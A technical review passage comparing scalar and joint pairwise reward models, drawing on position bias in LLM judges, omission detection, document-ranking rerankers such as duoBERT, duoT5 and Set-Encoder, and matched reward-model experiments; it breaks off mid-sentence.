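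A model can develop a position bias even when its training data favours no position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained models on sequences in which the useful item was equally likely to appear anywhere. The models still favoured earlier items, and more layers made the bias stronger.

But the mask can't be the whole explanation, because decoders with the same mask favour different positions. When Wang and colleagues tested Qwen-1.5-4B on all of RewardBench, its accuracy was 29.5% with the better response first and 76.6% with it second. Larger models tended to favour the first response. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons of summaries in which the judge's choice depended on the order. Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the second text in both orders in 794 of 908 such cases and the first in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second, choosing it in 273 of 329 cases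 and the first in 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was closer to even, choosing the second in 68 of 142 cases and the first in 38.

The apparent severity of the problem depends on the measure. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges with the responses in both orders and measured how far the first position's win rate was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. But a judge whose verdicts change with the order still scores zero if it favours the first position as often as the second. This may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro scores so well despite the inconsistency that Feng and colleagues found.

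Counting changed verdicts gives higher figures. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare responses that contain advertising and found that an average of 31.4% of decisions failed to carry over correctly when the responses swapped places. The best judge's failure rate was 24.4%. On long texts, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) measured inconsistency of 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on one dataset and 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on another.

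Position bias seems especially likely when differences are subtle. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) used texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and found that position bias occurs mostly on pairs close together in the teachers' ranking. The texts in those pairs were similar in difficulty, but not necessarily in wording.

### What an order swap repairs

Some simple algebra shows what an order swap can recover. Let s(a, b) be a joint model's output when a comes first, with positive values favouring the first response. Suppose it is the sum of a real preference for a, d, and a constant bias towards the first position, β. Then s(a, b) = d + β and s(b, a) = -d + β, so

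(s(a, b) - s(b, a)) / 2 = d

Averaging the outputs from both orders, after reversing the sign of the second, cancels the position bias, however large it is. If d = 0.5 and β = -2, the outputs are -1.5 and -2.5, so the response shown second wins both times. Counting only wins gives a tie, but the average is 0.5, which recovers the preference for a. Having the judge's probabilities rather than just its verdicts therefore matters for near-identical pairs, where d may be small.

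The cancellation is exact only if the bias is the same in both runs. If the judge detects the dates in neither run, d is zero and averaging gives a tie. In a causal decoder, though, swapping the order puts each response second once, where its tokens can attend to the other response.

Developers can also try to reduce order bias during training. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, put both orders of every pair in the same training batch and add a penalty when the two verdicts are inconsistent. They still average the results from both orders when using the model, partly because this guarantees a win probability of exactly 0.5 for identical responses.

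Removing bias doesn't always make a judge more accurate. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied a related bias, towards scores listed at certain positions in a grading rubric. Balancing the order of the scores improved agreement with people only for judges that were strongly biased.

### Changing the attention pattern

Wang and colleagues tried to remove the cause instead. Their method, PINE, changes how an existing decoder runs and needs no training. Tokens within a response still attend only backwards, but each response can attend to the whole of the other. PINE then reassigns the position numbers so that each response counts as the last one while the model processes it, and is in effect read second. For the tokens that follow both responses, PINE puts the response that receives more attention in the nearer position. Wang and colleagues prove that the output no longer depends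 on the order of the responses if every layer and head uses PINE.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning problems for six of the nine models tested. The "average" column is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Model | Better response first | Better response second | Average | Random order | PINE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
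| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen-1.5-32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |

Wang and colleagues compare PINE with random order and report gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases. Their random-order baseline is oddly low for four of the models. A random order mixes the two fixed orders, so its accuracy should be close to their average, but for these four it is lower than both. Measured against that average, PINE's mean gain across all nine models is 3.6 points instead of 7.1, and Llama-3-8B gains almost nothing. Across all of RewardBench, the mean gain is under one point.

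There is still some evidence that two-way attention helps on reasoning problems, even in models that never trained with it. PINE also did better on these problems than running both orders and combining the results, by 73.4% to 69.0% for Llama-3-8B and 63.0% to 58.2% for Qwen-1.5-7B. Across the full benchmark, the two methods were within a point of each other. Both take about twice as long as a normal run.

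### Why missing text is harder to find

Now suppose the second Suez answer leaves out the sentence with the date. Every token in it has a match in the first answer, and the missing sentence has no tokens there to provide keys for attention. The unmatched tokens are all in the first answer, and in a causal decoder those can't attend to the second. If the order is reversed, the extra sentence's tokens can attend back to the shorter answer, where they have no counterpart. A bidirectional model could use that mismatch in either order. This is a prediction from the architecture, but there is good evidence that language models struggle with omissions.

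*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models by showing them a document followed by a copy with about 10% of its elements removed, and asking them to list the missing elements. The 4,302 tasks use lines of poetry, number sequences and changes to computer code, and average about 5,000 tokens. A short program could solve them all. Scores are F1, which penalises both missed elements and false alarms. Gemini-2.5-flash scored highest at 71.2%, followed by Claude-3.7-Sonnet at 69.6%, both with extended reasoning. GPT-4o scored 42.0%, and no model scored above 40.0% on code.

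Models detected added lines far more easily than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poetry and at least 86.2% on code. But the inserted lines came from Harry Potter, so a model could have identified many of them without comparing the documents.

They then put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something, which gave the model a token to attend to. Claude-3.7-Sonnet (without extended reasoning) rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama-4-Maverick from 40.2% to 62.1%. This fits their explanation that a model can't attend to a gap. The result isn't conclusive, because the markers also show where each omission is and how many there are, which would help any reader.

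Those models are now old, but the weakness also appears in newer work. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked models to review sets of acceptable answers. When two answers were missing from a set, the models recovered them only 10-15% of the time. A frontier model added answers more readily but was no better at finding the missing ones.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether judges score a clinical note lower when it has a flaw. Each judge read the transcript of a consultation and one note at a time. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note scored below the same note without the flaw 79-94% of the time when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 50-63% of the time when it was an omission. Rewording the prompt or taking votes didn't produce usable detection. Listing the facts in the transcript first, and then checking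 the note for each one, helped somewhat. A single prompt that did this flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the sound notes.

The list turns a gap into text that the model can look up. In a joint comparison, a more complete response could do the same, since it contains what the other lacks. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so it depends on what it has learned about what a good answer should contain. The joint model still has to determine whether the extra content is necessary or just padding.

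## Evidence from document ranking

A search engine's task is much like a preference model's, because it has to put the most useful of many texts first for a given query. Researchers have studied whether a ranker should read the query and a document together, and whether it should read two documents together. People often confuse these two questions, but the second is much closer to whether a preference model should read two responses together.

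### Reading the query with the document

A bi-encoder encodes the query and the document separately, while a cross-encoder reads both in one input. In the notation of *Efficient Document Ranking with Learnable Late Interactions* (2024), slightly simplified, the scores for a query q and a document d are:

bi-encoder: s(q, d) = pool(T₁(q)) · pool(T₂(d))

cross-encoder: s(q, d) = w · pool(T(q, d))

Each T is a transformer, "pool" combines all the token vectors into one, and w is a learned list of weights. The dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. A cross-encoder can relate the words of the query to those of the document in every layer, while a bi-encoder combines the two texts only in the final product.

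Bi-encoders remain popular because they take little computation. A search engine can compute its document vectors in advance and then run the model only once for each new query. A cross-encoder has to run once for every query-document pair, so search systems usually pick some candidates with a method that takes less computation, then rerank them with the cross-encoder.

Much of the evidence comes from MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million short passages with real questions from Bing users. The usual measure is MRR@10. A system earns 1 for a question if the first relevant passage is at the top of its list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to 1/10, and nothing if it is lower. The score is the average over all questions, multiplied here by 100. Huang and Chen (2024), in *PAIRDISTILL*, give results for rankers of every kind:

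| Ranker | What it reads together | MRR@10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPR | Nothing | 34.8 |
| GTR-XXL | Nothing | 38.8 |
| ColBERTv2 | Nothing, but it compares the texts token by token at the end | 39.7 |
| MiniLM | The query and one passage | 40.5 |
| monoT5 | The query and one passage | 40.6 |
| duoT5 | The query and two passages | 41.5 |

The cross-encoder monoT5 scores 5.8 points higher than DPR, a basic bi-encoder, but better bi-encoders close most of that gap. *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* (2021) introduced GTR-XXL to test whether larger encoders could overcome the limits of a single dot product. ColBERTv2, which keeps a vector for every token, scores within a point of monoT5. These models also differ in size and training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reading the texts together.

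Reranking improves the results of even a strong retriever. In *Set-Encoder*, Schlatt, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) reranked the top 100 passages from ColBERTv2 with monoELECTRA, a cross-encoder that reads one passage at a time. They measured ranking quality with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top. Reranking raised the score from 0.732 to 0.765 on the 2019 queries of TREC Deep Learning, a standard search benchmark, and from 0.724 to 0.799 on the 2020 queries.

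### Near-identical sentences

Ordinary search results rarely differ by only a word or two. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is a test set of sentence pairs that do, and a model has to decide whether the two sentences in each pair mean the same thing. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" use the same words but differ in meaning. Zhang and colleagues made such pairs by swapping words within a sentence. They made most of the true paraphrases by translating sentences into German and back. Five people labelled each pair.

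Zhang and colleagues first found that reading two sentences together does not ensure that a model detects subtle differences. They trained BERT, an early transformer with two-way attention, on ordinary pairs of questions from the website Quora, giving it both sentences in one input. It reached 90.5% accuracy on ordinary pairs but only 33.5% on PAWS pairs from the same source. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that labelled every pair a paraphrase would have done about as well. *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020) repeated the test and got 32.9%. BERT could attend from one sentence to the other, but word order had mattered little in its training data. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to that data, accuracy on PAWS rose to 85.0%, with no loss on ordinary pairs.

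Models that encode the sentences separately gained less from the same data. A BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence in both directions, went from 34.8% to 57.6%. Zhang and colleagues also trained their models on a larger set from Wikipedia, with and without first training them on 656,000 automatically labelled pairs:

| Model | Uses context within each sentence | Links words across sentences | Human labels only | With extra pairs first |
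| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bag of words | No | No | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| BiLSTM | Yes | No | 71.1% | 80.8% |
| DecAtt | No | Yes | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| DecAtt with BiLSTM | Yes | Yes | 68.6% | 88.8% |
| DIIN | Yes | Yes | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| BERT | Yes | Yes | 90.4% | 91.9% |

DecAtt, which links words across sentences without any context, barely beats the roughly 56% that answering "not a paraphrase" every time would score. Comparing DIIN with the BiLSTM is more useful than comparing either with BERT, because neither had BERT's pretraining. DIIN has only 590,000 parameters but led by 17.5 points, which shrank to 11 with the extra pairs. A model that encodes sentences separately can therefore learn a good deal about small differences from enough examples, but in this experiment it didn't catch up.

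*Cross-lingual paraphrase identification* (2024) found a similar gap on PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS. The cross-encoder mBERT scored 87.2% and the bi-encoder LaBSE 79.3%, although LaBSE has more than twice as many parameters. The paper's main explanation is that a cross-encoder processes both sentences at once. The models were also pretrained differently, which could account for some of the gap.

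PAWS is the closest match in this literature to the Suez pair, because its paired texts are nearly identical. It is good evidence that joint reading helps a model locate a small difference and tell whether it changes the meaning. But PAWS doesn't test whether a model can tell which version is right. In the flight example, neither sentence is wrong.

### Do bi-encoders lack capacity?

Bi-encoders may do worse than cross-encoders because a pair of vectors can't hold enough information, or because training doesn't make good use of the vectors. *In defense of dual-encoders for neural ranking* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2022) argues for the second explanation. It proves that, under mild conditions, the dot product of two separately computed vectors can approximate any continuous function that scores a query and a document, if the vectors can be as long as necessary.

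In Menon and colleagues' experiments, bi-encoders with large vectors fit the training set well but did much worse than cross-encoders on new queries. They call this a generalisation gap and attribute it to poorer margins, meaning that the relevant document outscored the irrelevant ones by less. They narrowed the gap with distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. The bi-encoder learned to match the cross-encoder's margin between the relevant document and the highest-scoring irrelevant one.

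Rozonoyer and colleagues still blamed limited capacity in 2026, because they had proved that vectors need a minimum length to produce every possible ordering of a collection. The two positions are compatible. Their formula implies that vectors would need about four million entries to produce every ordering of the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages, but real queries need only a tiny fraction of those orderings. They also cite an earlier result that, if a model only has to separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones, the vector length it needs grows no faster than the number of relevant documents. MS MARCO has about one relevant passage per query, so capacity probably doesn't limit bi-encoders there.

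### Where a reward model belongs

A scalar reward model already reads the prompt and the response together, so it corresponds to a cross-encoder. The performance gap between bi-encoders and cross-encoders would be evidence against a model that encoded the prompt and the response separately and compared the two vectors, not against a scalar reward model.

| Search model | What it reads together | Closest preference model |
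| --- | --- | --- |
| Bi-encoder | Nothing | One that encodes the prompt and the response separately |
| Cross-encoder for one document | The query and one document | Scalar reward model |
| Ranker for two documents | The query and two documents | Joint pairwise model |
| Ranker for many documents | The query and a list of documents | Joint model that scores several responses at once |

To learn whether joint reading of responses helps, one should therefore compare the second row with the third and fourth.

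Even then, document ranking is only loosely comparable to judging responses. In search, the query usually contains what the ranker needs to judge a passage. If somebody asks about low liver enzymes and a passage discusses high ones, the input shows the mismatch. But a request for a short history of the Suez Canal doesn't include the year the canal opened, so the evaluator has to supply it. Ranking experiments mostly test how well a model matches a text to a request, and are weaker evidence of how well it checks facts.

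### Adding a second document

Nogueira, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT*, built both kinds of ranker from the same pretrained model. monoBERT reads the query and one candidate passage. A small layer on top of BERT's summary vector then gives the probability that the passage is relevant. duoBERT reads the query, passage i and passage j, and outputs p(i, j), the probability that i is more relevant than j. Its training pairs always contain one relevant and one irrelevant passage, and the loss is binary cross-entropy on which is which. (Fitting two passages into BERT's 512 tokens meant cutting fewer than 1% of them short.)

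A search engine needs a ranked list, so Nogueira and colleagues turn the pairwise probabilities into one score per passage by adding them up:

s_i = Σ_{j ≠ i} p(i, j)

duoBERT scores a passage by adding up its probabilities of beating each other passage, so if passage 1 beats passage 2 with probability 0.9 and passage 3 with probability 0.6, its score is 1.5. If duoBERT behaved exactly like a Bradley-Terry model, without any interaction between passages, then p(i, j) would equal σ(f(i) - f(j)) for some score f. A passage with a higher f would be more likely to beat every other passage, so the sums would put the passages in the same order as f. duoBERT can therefore rank passages better than monoBERT only if it has learned a better f or if its probabilities depend on the pair in a way that a single score per passage can't reproduce.

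In the full system, a keyword search called BM25 finds 1,000 passages, monoBERT scores each of them, and duoBERT compares the best 50 in pairs. Comparing each pair in both orders takes 50 × 49 = 2,450 runs, more than twice the 1,000 runs monoBERT takes. Comparing only the best 20 reduces duoBERT's total to 380 runs.

| System | MS MARCO development set (MRR@10) | MS MARCO test set (MRR@10) | TREC CAR (MAP) |
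| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 15.3 |
| With monoBERT | 37.2 | 36.5 | 34.8 |
| With monoBERT and duoBERT | 38.2 | 37.0 | 36.9 |

TREC CAR is a test built from Wikipedia sections, and MAP depends on the positions of all the relevant passages instead of just the first. Nogueira and colleagues think this is the main reason the gains are larger on TREC CAR. On the MS MARCO test set, monoBERT improved on keyword search by 17.5 points and duoBERT added another 0.5.

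The method of combining comparisons affected the score more than showing the model a second passage did. Counting how many other passages each passage beat gave 38.3 on the development set, almost the same as adding the probabilities. Using only each passage's most favorable comparison gave 32.6, well below monoBERT alone.

Nogueira and colleagues give one example that closely resembles a subtle discrepancy. For the query "what causes low liver enzymes", monoBERT ranked a passage about *elevated* liver enzymes first and the right passage, which mentions "reduced production", 47th. duoBERT ranked the right passage first and the wrong one seventh. Reading "reduced" next to "elevated" may have helped. But Nogueira and colleagues picked this example to illustrate duoBERT's strengths, and monoBERT could have detected the mismatch without a second passage because its input contained both "low"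 and "elevated".

The average gain is hard to interpret for a similar reason. duoBERT scores each passage 49 times as the first of a pair, each time with a different second passage, and adding up those scores averages out some of the errors. monoBERT scores each passage once. Their losses also differ, since monoBERT learns whether a passage is relevant and duoBERT learns which of two passages is more relevant. Without a ranker that reads one passage at a time but learns from a pairwise loss, one can't tell how much of the gain comes from reading the second passage.

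### The same design with a larger model

Pradeep, Nogueira and Lin (2021), in *The Expando-Mono-Duo Design Pattern for Text Ranking with Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, replaced BERT with T5, a model that takes text in and produces text. monoT5's input consists of the query, one document and the word "Relevant:", and the model learns to answer "true" or "false". Its score is the probability of "true" when only those two words are allowed. duoT5's input has two documents, and "true" means the first is more relevant. The best way to combine its verdicts builds in an order swap:

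s_i = Σ_{j ≠ i} (p(i, j) + 1 - p(j, i))

On the MS MARCO development set, the three-billion-parameter monoT5 scored 40.9, and adding duoT5 raised the score to 42.0. The gain is statistically significant, and most of it came from reordering the first few passages. But Pradeep and colleagues started duoT5 from the finished monoT5 and trained it for another 50,000 steps, so duoT5 had more training as well as a second document to compare.

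They also tested whether the extra computation would be better used on a larger model. A small monoT5 scored 38.1, and adding a duoT5 of the same size raised the score to 39.2. The three-billion-parameter monoT5 alone scored 39.8 without document expansion, a step that adds likely queries to each passage before the keyword search and accounts for the higher figures above. In this case, the larger model, reading one document at a time, beat the two smaller models combined.

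Pradeep and colleagues also conclude that duoT5 helps only if it is at least as large as monoT5, but their figures don't clearly support this. They compare a large monoT5 plus a small duoT5 with a large monoT5 alone, and both scored 40.9. However, they list the first run without document expansion and the second with it. The large monoT5 alone scored 39.8 without expansion, so unless they mislabelled the run, the small duoT5 added 1.1 points.

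The largest gain came on TREC-COVID, a series of search tests on coronavirus research papers that neither model had trained on. In the fifth round, adding duoT5 raised nDCG@20 from 0.712 to 0.754 with document expansion and from 0.696 to 0.746 without it, but in the third round it raised nDCG@10 only from 0.660 to 0.663. Comparing two documents plausibly helps most where a model's scores are poorly calibrated, as they may be in an unfamiliar field, but two rounds of one competition aren't enough to establish that.

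### Rankers that read many documents

Newer rerankers put a list of passages into one input. RankGPT-4o prompts GPT-4o to write out the passages' numbers in order of relevance. It moves from the bottom of the list to the top in overlapping windows, usually of 20 passages each. RankZephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters, works the same way. Schlatt and colleagues compared both with monoELECTRA, which reads one passage at a time, and with their own Set-Encoder.

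Set-Encoder puts each passage in a separate input with the query and adds an interaction token to each input. This token gathers information about its passage, and the words of every other passage can attend to it. All the interaction tokens have the same position number, so the order of the passages can't affect the result.

The scores below are averages over four settings, which combine two sets of queries with two ways of finding the first 100 passages.

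| Ranker | What it reads together | Average nDCG@10 | Seconds to rank 100 passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| monoELECTRA (330 million parameters) | The query and one passage | 0.756 | 0.2 |
| Set-Encoder (330 million parameters) | The query and one passage, linked to the others by interaction tokens | 0.760 | 0.2 |
| RankGPT-4o | The query and 20 passages | 0.755 | 18.8 |
| RankGPT-4o, full list | The query and 100 passages | 0.755 | 7.4 |
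| RankZephyr | The query and 20 passages | 0.747 | 24.0 |

There is practically no difference. monoELECTRA also beat RankZephyr on nine of 13 other collections. Schlatt and colleagues conclude that ordinary relevance ranking doesn't really need interaction between passages. This contradicts most earlier work, including the duoBERT and duoT5 papers. They suggest that monoELECTRA did well partly because it had better training data than earlier one-passage models, which fits the suspicion that some of the older gains came from weak baselines.

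The other reasons they give concern the test. Annotators judged each passage in these collections without regard to the others, and the scoring doesn't penalise near-duplicates. Relevance therefore depends only on the query and one passage, so a good independent score should be enough.

Joint reading can also make a ranker sensitive to the order of the passages. When Schlatt and colleagues gave RankGPT-4o the passages in the worst possible order, its accuracy fell substantially. Set-Encoder and monoELECTRA are designed so that passage order does not affect their rankings.

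Set-Encoder shares only a single vector per passage with the other passages. That may be enough to convey what a passage is about but not which year it gives for a canal's opening, so Set-Encoder's results alone would be weak evidence about full attention between responses. But RankGPT-4o and RankZephyr have full attention, and they did no better.

### When the other documents matter

Schlatt and colleagues then changed the task so that a passage's value did depend on its neighbours. A ranker should now put only one passage from each group of near-duplicates near the top, because the rest add no new information. They scored the rankings with α-nDCG@10, which gives credit almost exclusively to the first passage from each group.

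Training Set-Encoder for novelty alone didn't help it beat monoELECTRA. Schlatt and colleagues suspected that it had never learned to use its interaction tokens, since ordinary relevance data don't require them. So in the first stage of training, they also copied one passage in each set and had the model identify the duplicate, which a model that sees one passage at a time can't do.

| Model, after training for novelty | 2019 queries (α-nDCG@10) | 2020 queries (α-nDCG@10) |
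| --- | --- | --- |
| monoELECTRA | 0.785 | 0.753 |
| Set-Encoder | 0.779 | 0.743 |
| Set-Encoder with the duplicate exercise | 0.821 | 0.803 |

After training for novelty, Set-Encoder scored clearly higher than monoELECTRA, but with so few queries the difference isn't statistically significant. Some improvement on this measure is also possible without joint reading. The same training raised monoELECTRA's score from 0.718 to 0.785 on the 2019 queries, even though it can't detect duplicates.

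The duplicate exercise is more relevant to preference models than the novelty task. A response's factual accuracy doesn't depend on the other response, so the novelty result doesn't apply to the Suez pair. But Set-Encoder had a working connection between passages and didn't use it until training required it. Similarly, BERT could attend between the two sentences in a PAWS pair but failed on the task until it had trained on enough of these pairs. A joint reward model trained on ordinary preference pairs could easily leave its ability to compare responses unused too. Developers who want it to compare details probably need to include training pairs that can't be judged without doing so.

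### Teaching a one-document ranker with pairwise verdicts

If joint reading does produce better judgments, a developer might need it only during training. A joint ranker can label many pairs once, and the developer can then use those labels to train a model that processes each document separately and needs less compute.

Huang and Chen tried this with duoT5 as the teacher and ColBERTv2 as the student. ColBERTv2 encodes even the query and the passage separately. For each pair of passages, they convert the student's two scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and train the student to match duoT5's p(i, j). They use only pairs ranked within ten places of each other, since the student already distinguishes the others. ColBERTv2's score on MS MARCO rose from 39.7 to 40.7, more than half the way to duoT5's 41.5 and level with the cross-encoders in the first table.

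Some of that gain could come from additional training, since the 39.7 is for ColBERTv2 as released. A test with DPR better isolates the effect of pairwise comparisons. Distilling a one-passage cross-encoder into DPR raised its score from 34.8 to 36.1, and adding duoT5's pairwise comparisons raised it to 36.8. Huang and Chen also adapted ColBERTv2 to three new subject areas, using a general language model as the teacher. Adding the teacher's pairwise comparisons to its one-passage scores improved nDCG@10 by 1.2 to 2.4 points.

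*Harnessing Pairwise Ranking Prompting Through Sample-Efficient Ranking Distillation* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of teacher more directly. Both teachers are Google's PaLM 2-L. One reads a single passage and judges whether it answers the query, and the passage's score is the probability of "yes". The other reads two passages and judges which is more relevant, for every pair and in both orders. The one-passage teacher scored 73.7 on nDCG@10 (multiplied by 100), and the two-passage teacher scored 76.2. The students are smaller Gemma models that read the query and one passage, so they are built like scalar reward models.

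| Student | Labels from the one-passage teacher | Labels from the two-passage teacher | Two-passage teacher, 2% of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 1, 2B | 61.6 | 74.1 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 69.5 | 76.9 | 73.6 |
| Gemma 1, 7B | 67.9 | 70.5 | 71.3 |

The best student scored slightly higher than the teacher that had compared every pair. Wu and colleagues say 2% of the pairs are enough to match the full set. This roughly holds for how often the students ordered two passages correctly (84.1% against 85.5% for the first model), but two of the three students lost more than two points of nDCG.

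Better labels can't easily explain the gap between students, because the two teachers differ by only 2.5 points, while the first student gained 12.5 from switching teachers. The students of the two-passage teacher learned from a pairwise loss, which needs only the order of two passages to be right, and that loss probably caused much of the gain. Wu and colleagues trained each student once and kept a fifth of the queries for testing, or about 45 across four years of TREC data. With so few queries, chance could easily produce a difference of a point or two, and it may explain why the largest student did better with 2% of the pairs than with all of them.

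monoELECTRA fits the same pattern. Schlatt and colleagues trained it, in its second stage, to reproduce RankZephyr's rankings. So the model they used to show that interaction between passages is unnecessary had learned from a teacher that reads 20 passages at once. Their result shows that a ranker can do without joint reading when it is in use, but not that joint reading contributed nothing to its training.

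Joint reading at inference therefore seems unnecessary for judging ordinary relevance. A student that reads one passage can match its teacher only if it can recover the information the teacher used from that passage and from what it has learned. Similarly, a scalar reward model trained on a joint judge's verdicts should be able to match the judge to the extent that its training covers the relevant facts. If the judge had corrected many wrong dates for the Suez Canal, the reward model could learn to score 1869 above 1896, but it would not have this help with a canal that never came up in training.

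Averages over ordinary search results could also hide lower accuracy on close pairs. Huang and Chen found that MiniLM, reading one passage at a time, disagreed with duoT5 on 31% of the pairs of passages ranked within ten places of each other. They treat duoT5 as the more accurate model because its overall score is just one point higher, but they didn't check which model was right on the pairs where the two disagreed.

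## Reward models trained both ways on the same data

Several groups have trained a scalar reward model and a joint model from the same base model on the same preference data. These experiments better isolate the effect of reading both responses together than document-ranking experiments do. The joint models usually score higher on average, by about 2 to 11 points, but the gain varies widely with the base model and the test, and on some tests the joint models do no better or do worse.

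### A large gain on reasoning problems

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, built both kinds of model from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model with eight billion parameters. They trained both on the same set of about 849,000 preference pairs from ten public datasets. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 labeled the preferred response in about two thirds of the pairs, and people labeled the rest.

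The scalar model is a standard reward model with a linear layer and the Bradley-Terry loss. The joint model keeps the language model's ordinary output. It reads the prompt and then the two responses, labelled A and B in random order, and learns to produce the letter of the better one. If it gives the two letters probabilities p_A and p_B, its predicted probability that A is better is p_A / (p_A + p_B).

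Both models went through the data once, but the joint model's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 2.5 times the scalar model's. The two models probably learned from a similar number of pairs per update. The batch size was 512 for the scalar model and 128 for the joint one, but the 128 seem to be blocks of 3,072 tokens, and the average lengths in the paper imply that each block holds about four pairs.

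Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, list both models in their results. Their last section combines four older test sets of ordinary preferences.

| RewardBench section | Pairs | Scalar model | Joint model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 358 | 99.4% | 98.3% | -1.1 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 65.1% | 65.8% | +0.7 |
| Safety | 740 | 87.8% | 89.7% | +1.9 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 86.4% | 94.7% | +8.3 |
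| Older test sets | 17,154 | 74.9% | 74.6% | -0.3 |

Only the Reasoning scores differ substantially. The scalar model leads by four pairs on Chat, and the joint model leads by three on Chat Hard. The small lead on Chat Hard gives little support to the idea that joint reading catches subtle differences, because Lambert and colleagues meant that section to test trick questions and "subtly different instruction responses".

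On Reasoning, joint reading cut the error rate from 13.6% to 5.3%. Reasoning contains 984 code pairs, each with a correct program and one with a bug, and 447 maths pairs, each with a reference solution written by a person and a wrong one written by a language model. A program and its buggy version resemble the two Suez answers, but two maths solutions can differ in almost every line. On the maths pairs, a model could also lower its error rate by telling human writing from a language model's.

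The gain in the Reasoning score could have come from code pairs, maths pairs or both, because the score is the average of the accuracies on each. Those two accuracies add up to 172.8 for the scalar model and 189.4 for the joint model. Since neither accuracy can exceed 100%, the scalar model got between 72.8% and 100% of the code pairs right, and the joint model between 89.4% and 100%. Joint reading could therefore have lowered accuracy on code by as much as 10.6 points or raised it by as much as 27.2.

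The joint model may have learned to compare reasoning because UltraInteract, one of its ten training datasets, supplied about 162,000 pairs of correct and incorrect reasoning. That would fit the earlier finding that BERT needed suitable training pairs before it could distinguish near-identical sentences.

Independent scoring doesn't necessarily limit a model of this size to 86.4%. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which scores each response separately, reached 97.3% on Reasoning and 76.8% on Chat Hard, ahead of both models. It was trained differently, so this isn't a matched comparison.

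Dong and colleagues later chose the scalar model to train a chatbot. It needs far fewer runs than the joint model to rank many responses, and they could easily subtract a length penalty from its scores. They also considered the two models comparable except on reasoning.

### Worse on familiar data, better elsewhere

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, matched the training settings more closely. They trained scalar and joint versions of two base models, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference data. The scalar and joint versions used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. The types of output and loss are the same as in *RLHF Workflow*.

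The models were tested on 1,000 new pairs from Unified-Feedback, on RewardBench, and on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The joint models scored each pair in both orders, and the two probabilities were averaged.

| Test | 8B, scalar | 8B, joint | 3B, scalar | 3B, joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unified-Feedback | 69.3% | 66.8% | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| RewardBench: Chat | 80.7% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 87.9% |
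| RewardBench: Chat Hard | 73.5% | 79.3% | 71.6% | 78.8% |
| RewardBench: Safety | 74.9% | 79.6% | 71.9% | 77.5% |
| RewardBench: Reasoning | 67.4% | 72.4% | 61.1% | 71.1% |
| RewardBench average | 74.1% | 80.0% | 72.8% | 78.8% |
| HHH-Alignment average | 76.0% | 80.3% | 76.1% | 77.2% |

The joint models did better on everything in the table except new pairs from the training source, where the scalar models did better. The results on the older test sets in RewardBench fit this pattern, since Dong and colleagues had trained on data from some of the same sources and their joint model had no advantage on those sets.

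If joint reading mainly helped a model notice small discrepancies, it should also help on familiar kinds of pairs. Wang and colleagues explain their results by overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training data that don't carry over to other data. They argue that a capable language model overfits easily when it only has to map one response to a score. The joint model's longer and more varied input makes its task harder, which pushes it to learn more general patterns. On this account, the second response could improve training even if the model never compares the two in detail.

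Another of their experiments partly supports this. They added a text-generation loss, a common way to reduce overfitting, to the scalar model's training. The 8B scalar model's RewardBench average rose from 74.1% to 77.4%, more than halfway to the joint model's 80.0%, and its accuracy on Unified-Feedback also rose. But the same change made the 3B scalar model worse on both tests.

The full GRAM model is also a joint reader, and it averages 85.1% on RewardBench with the 8B base model. Its 11-point lead over the scalar model overstates the effect of joint reading, because only GRAM had an extra training stage. In that stage it learns, without preference labels, to write two responses to a prompt one after the other. The loss is

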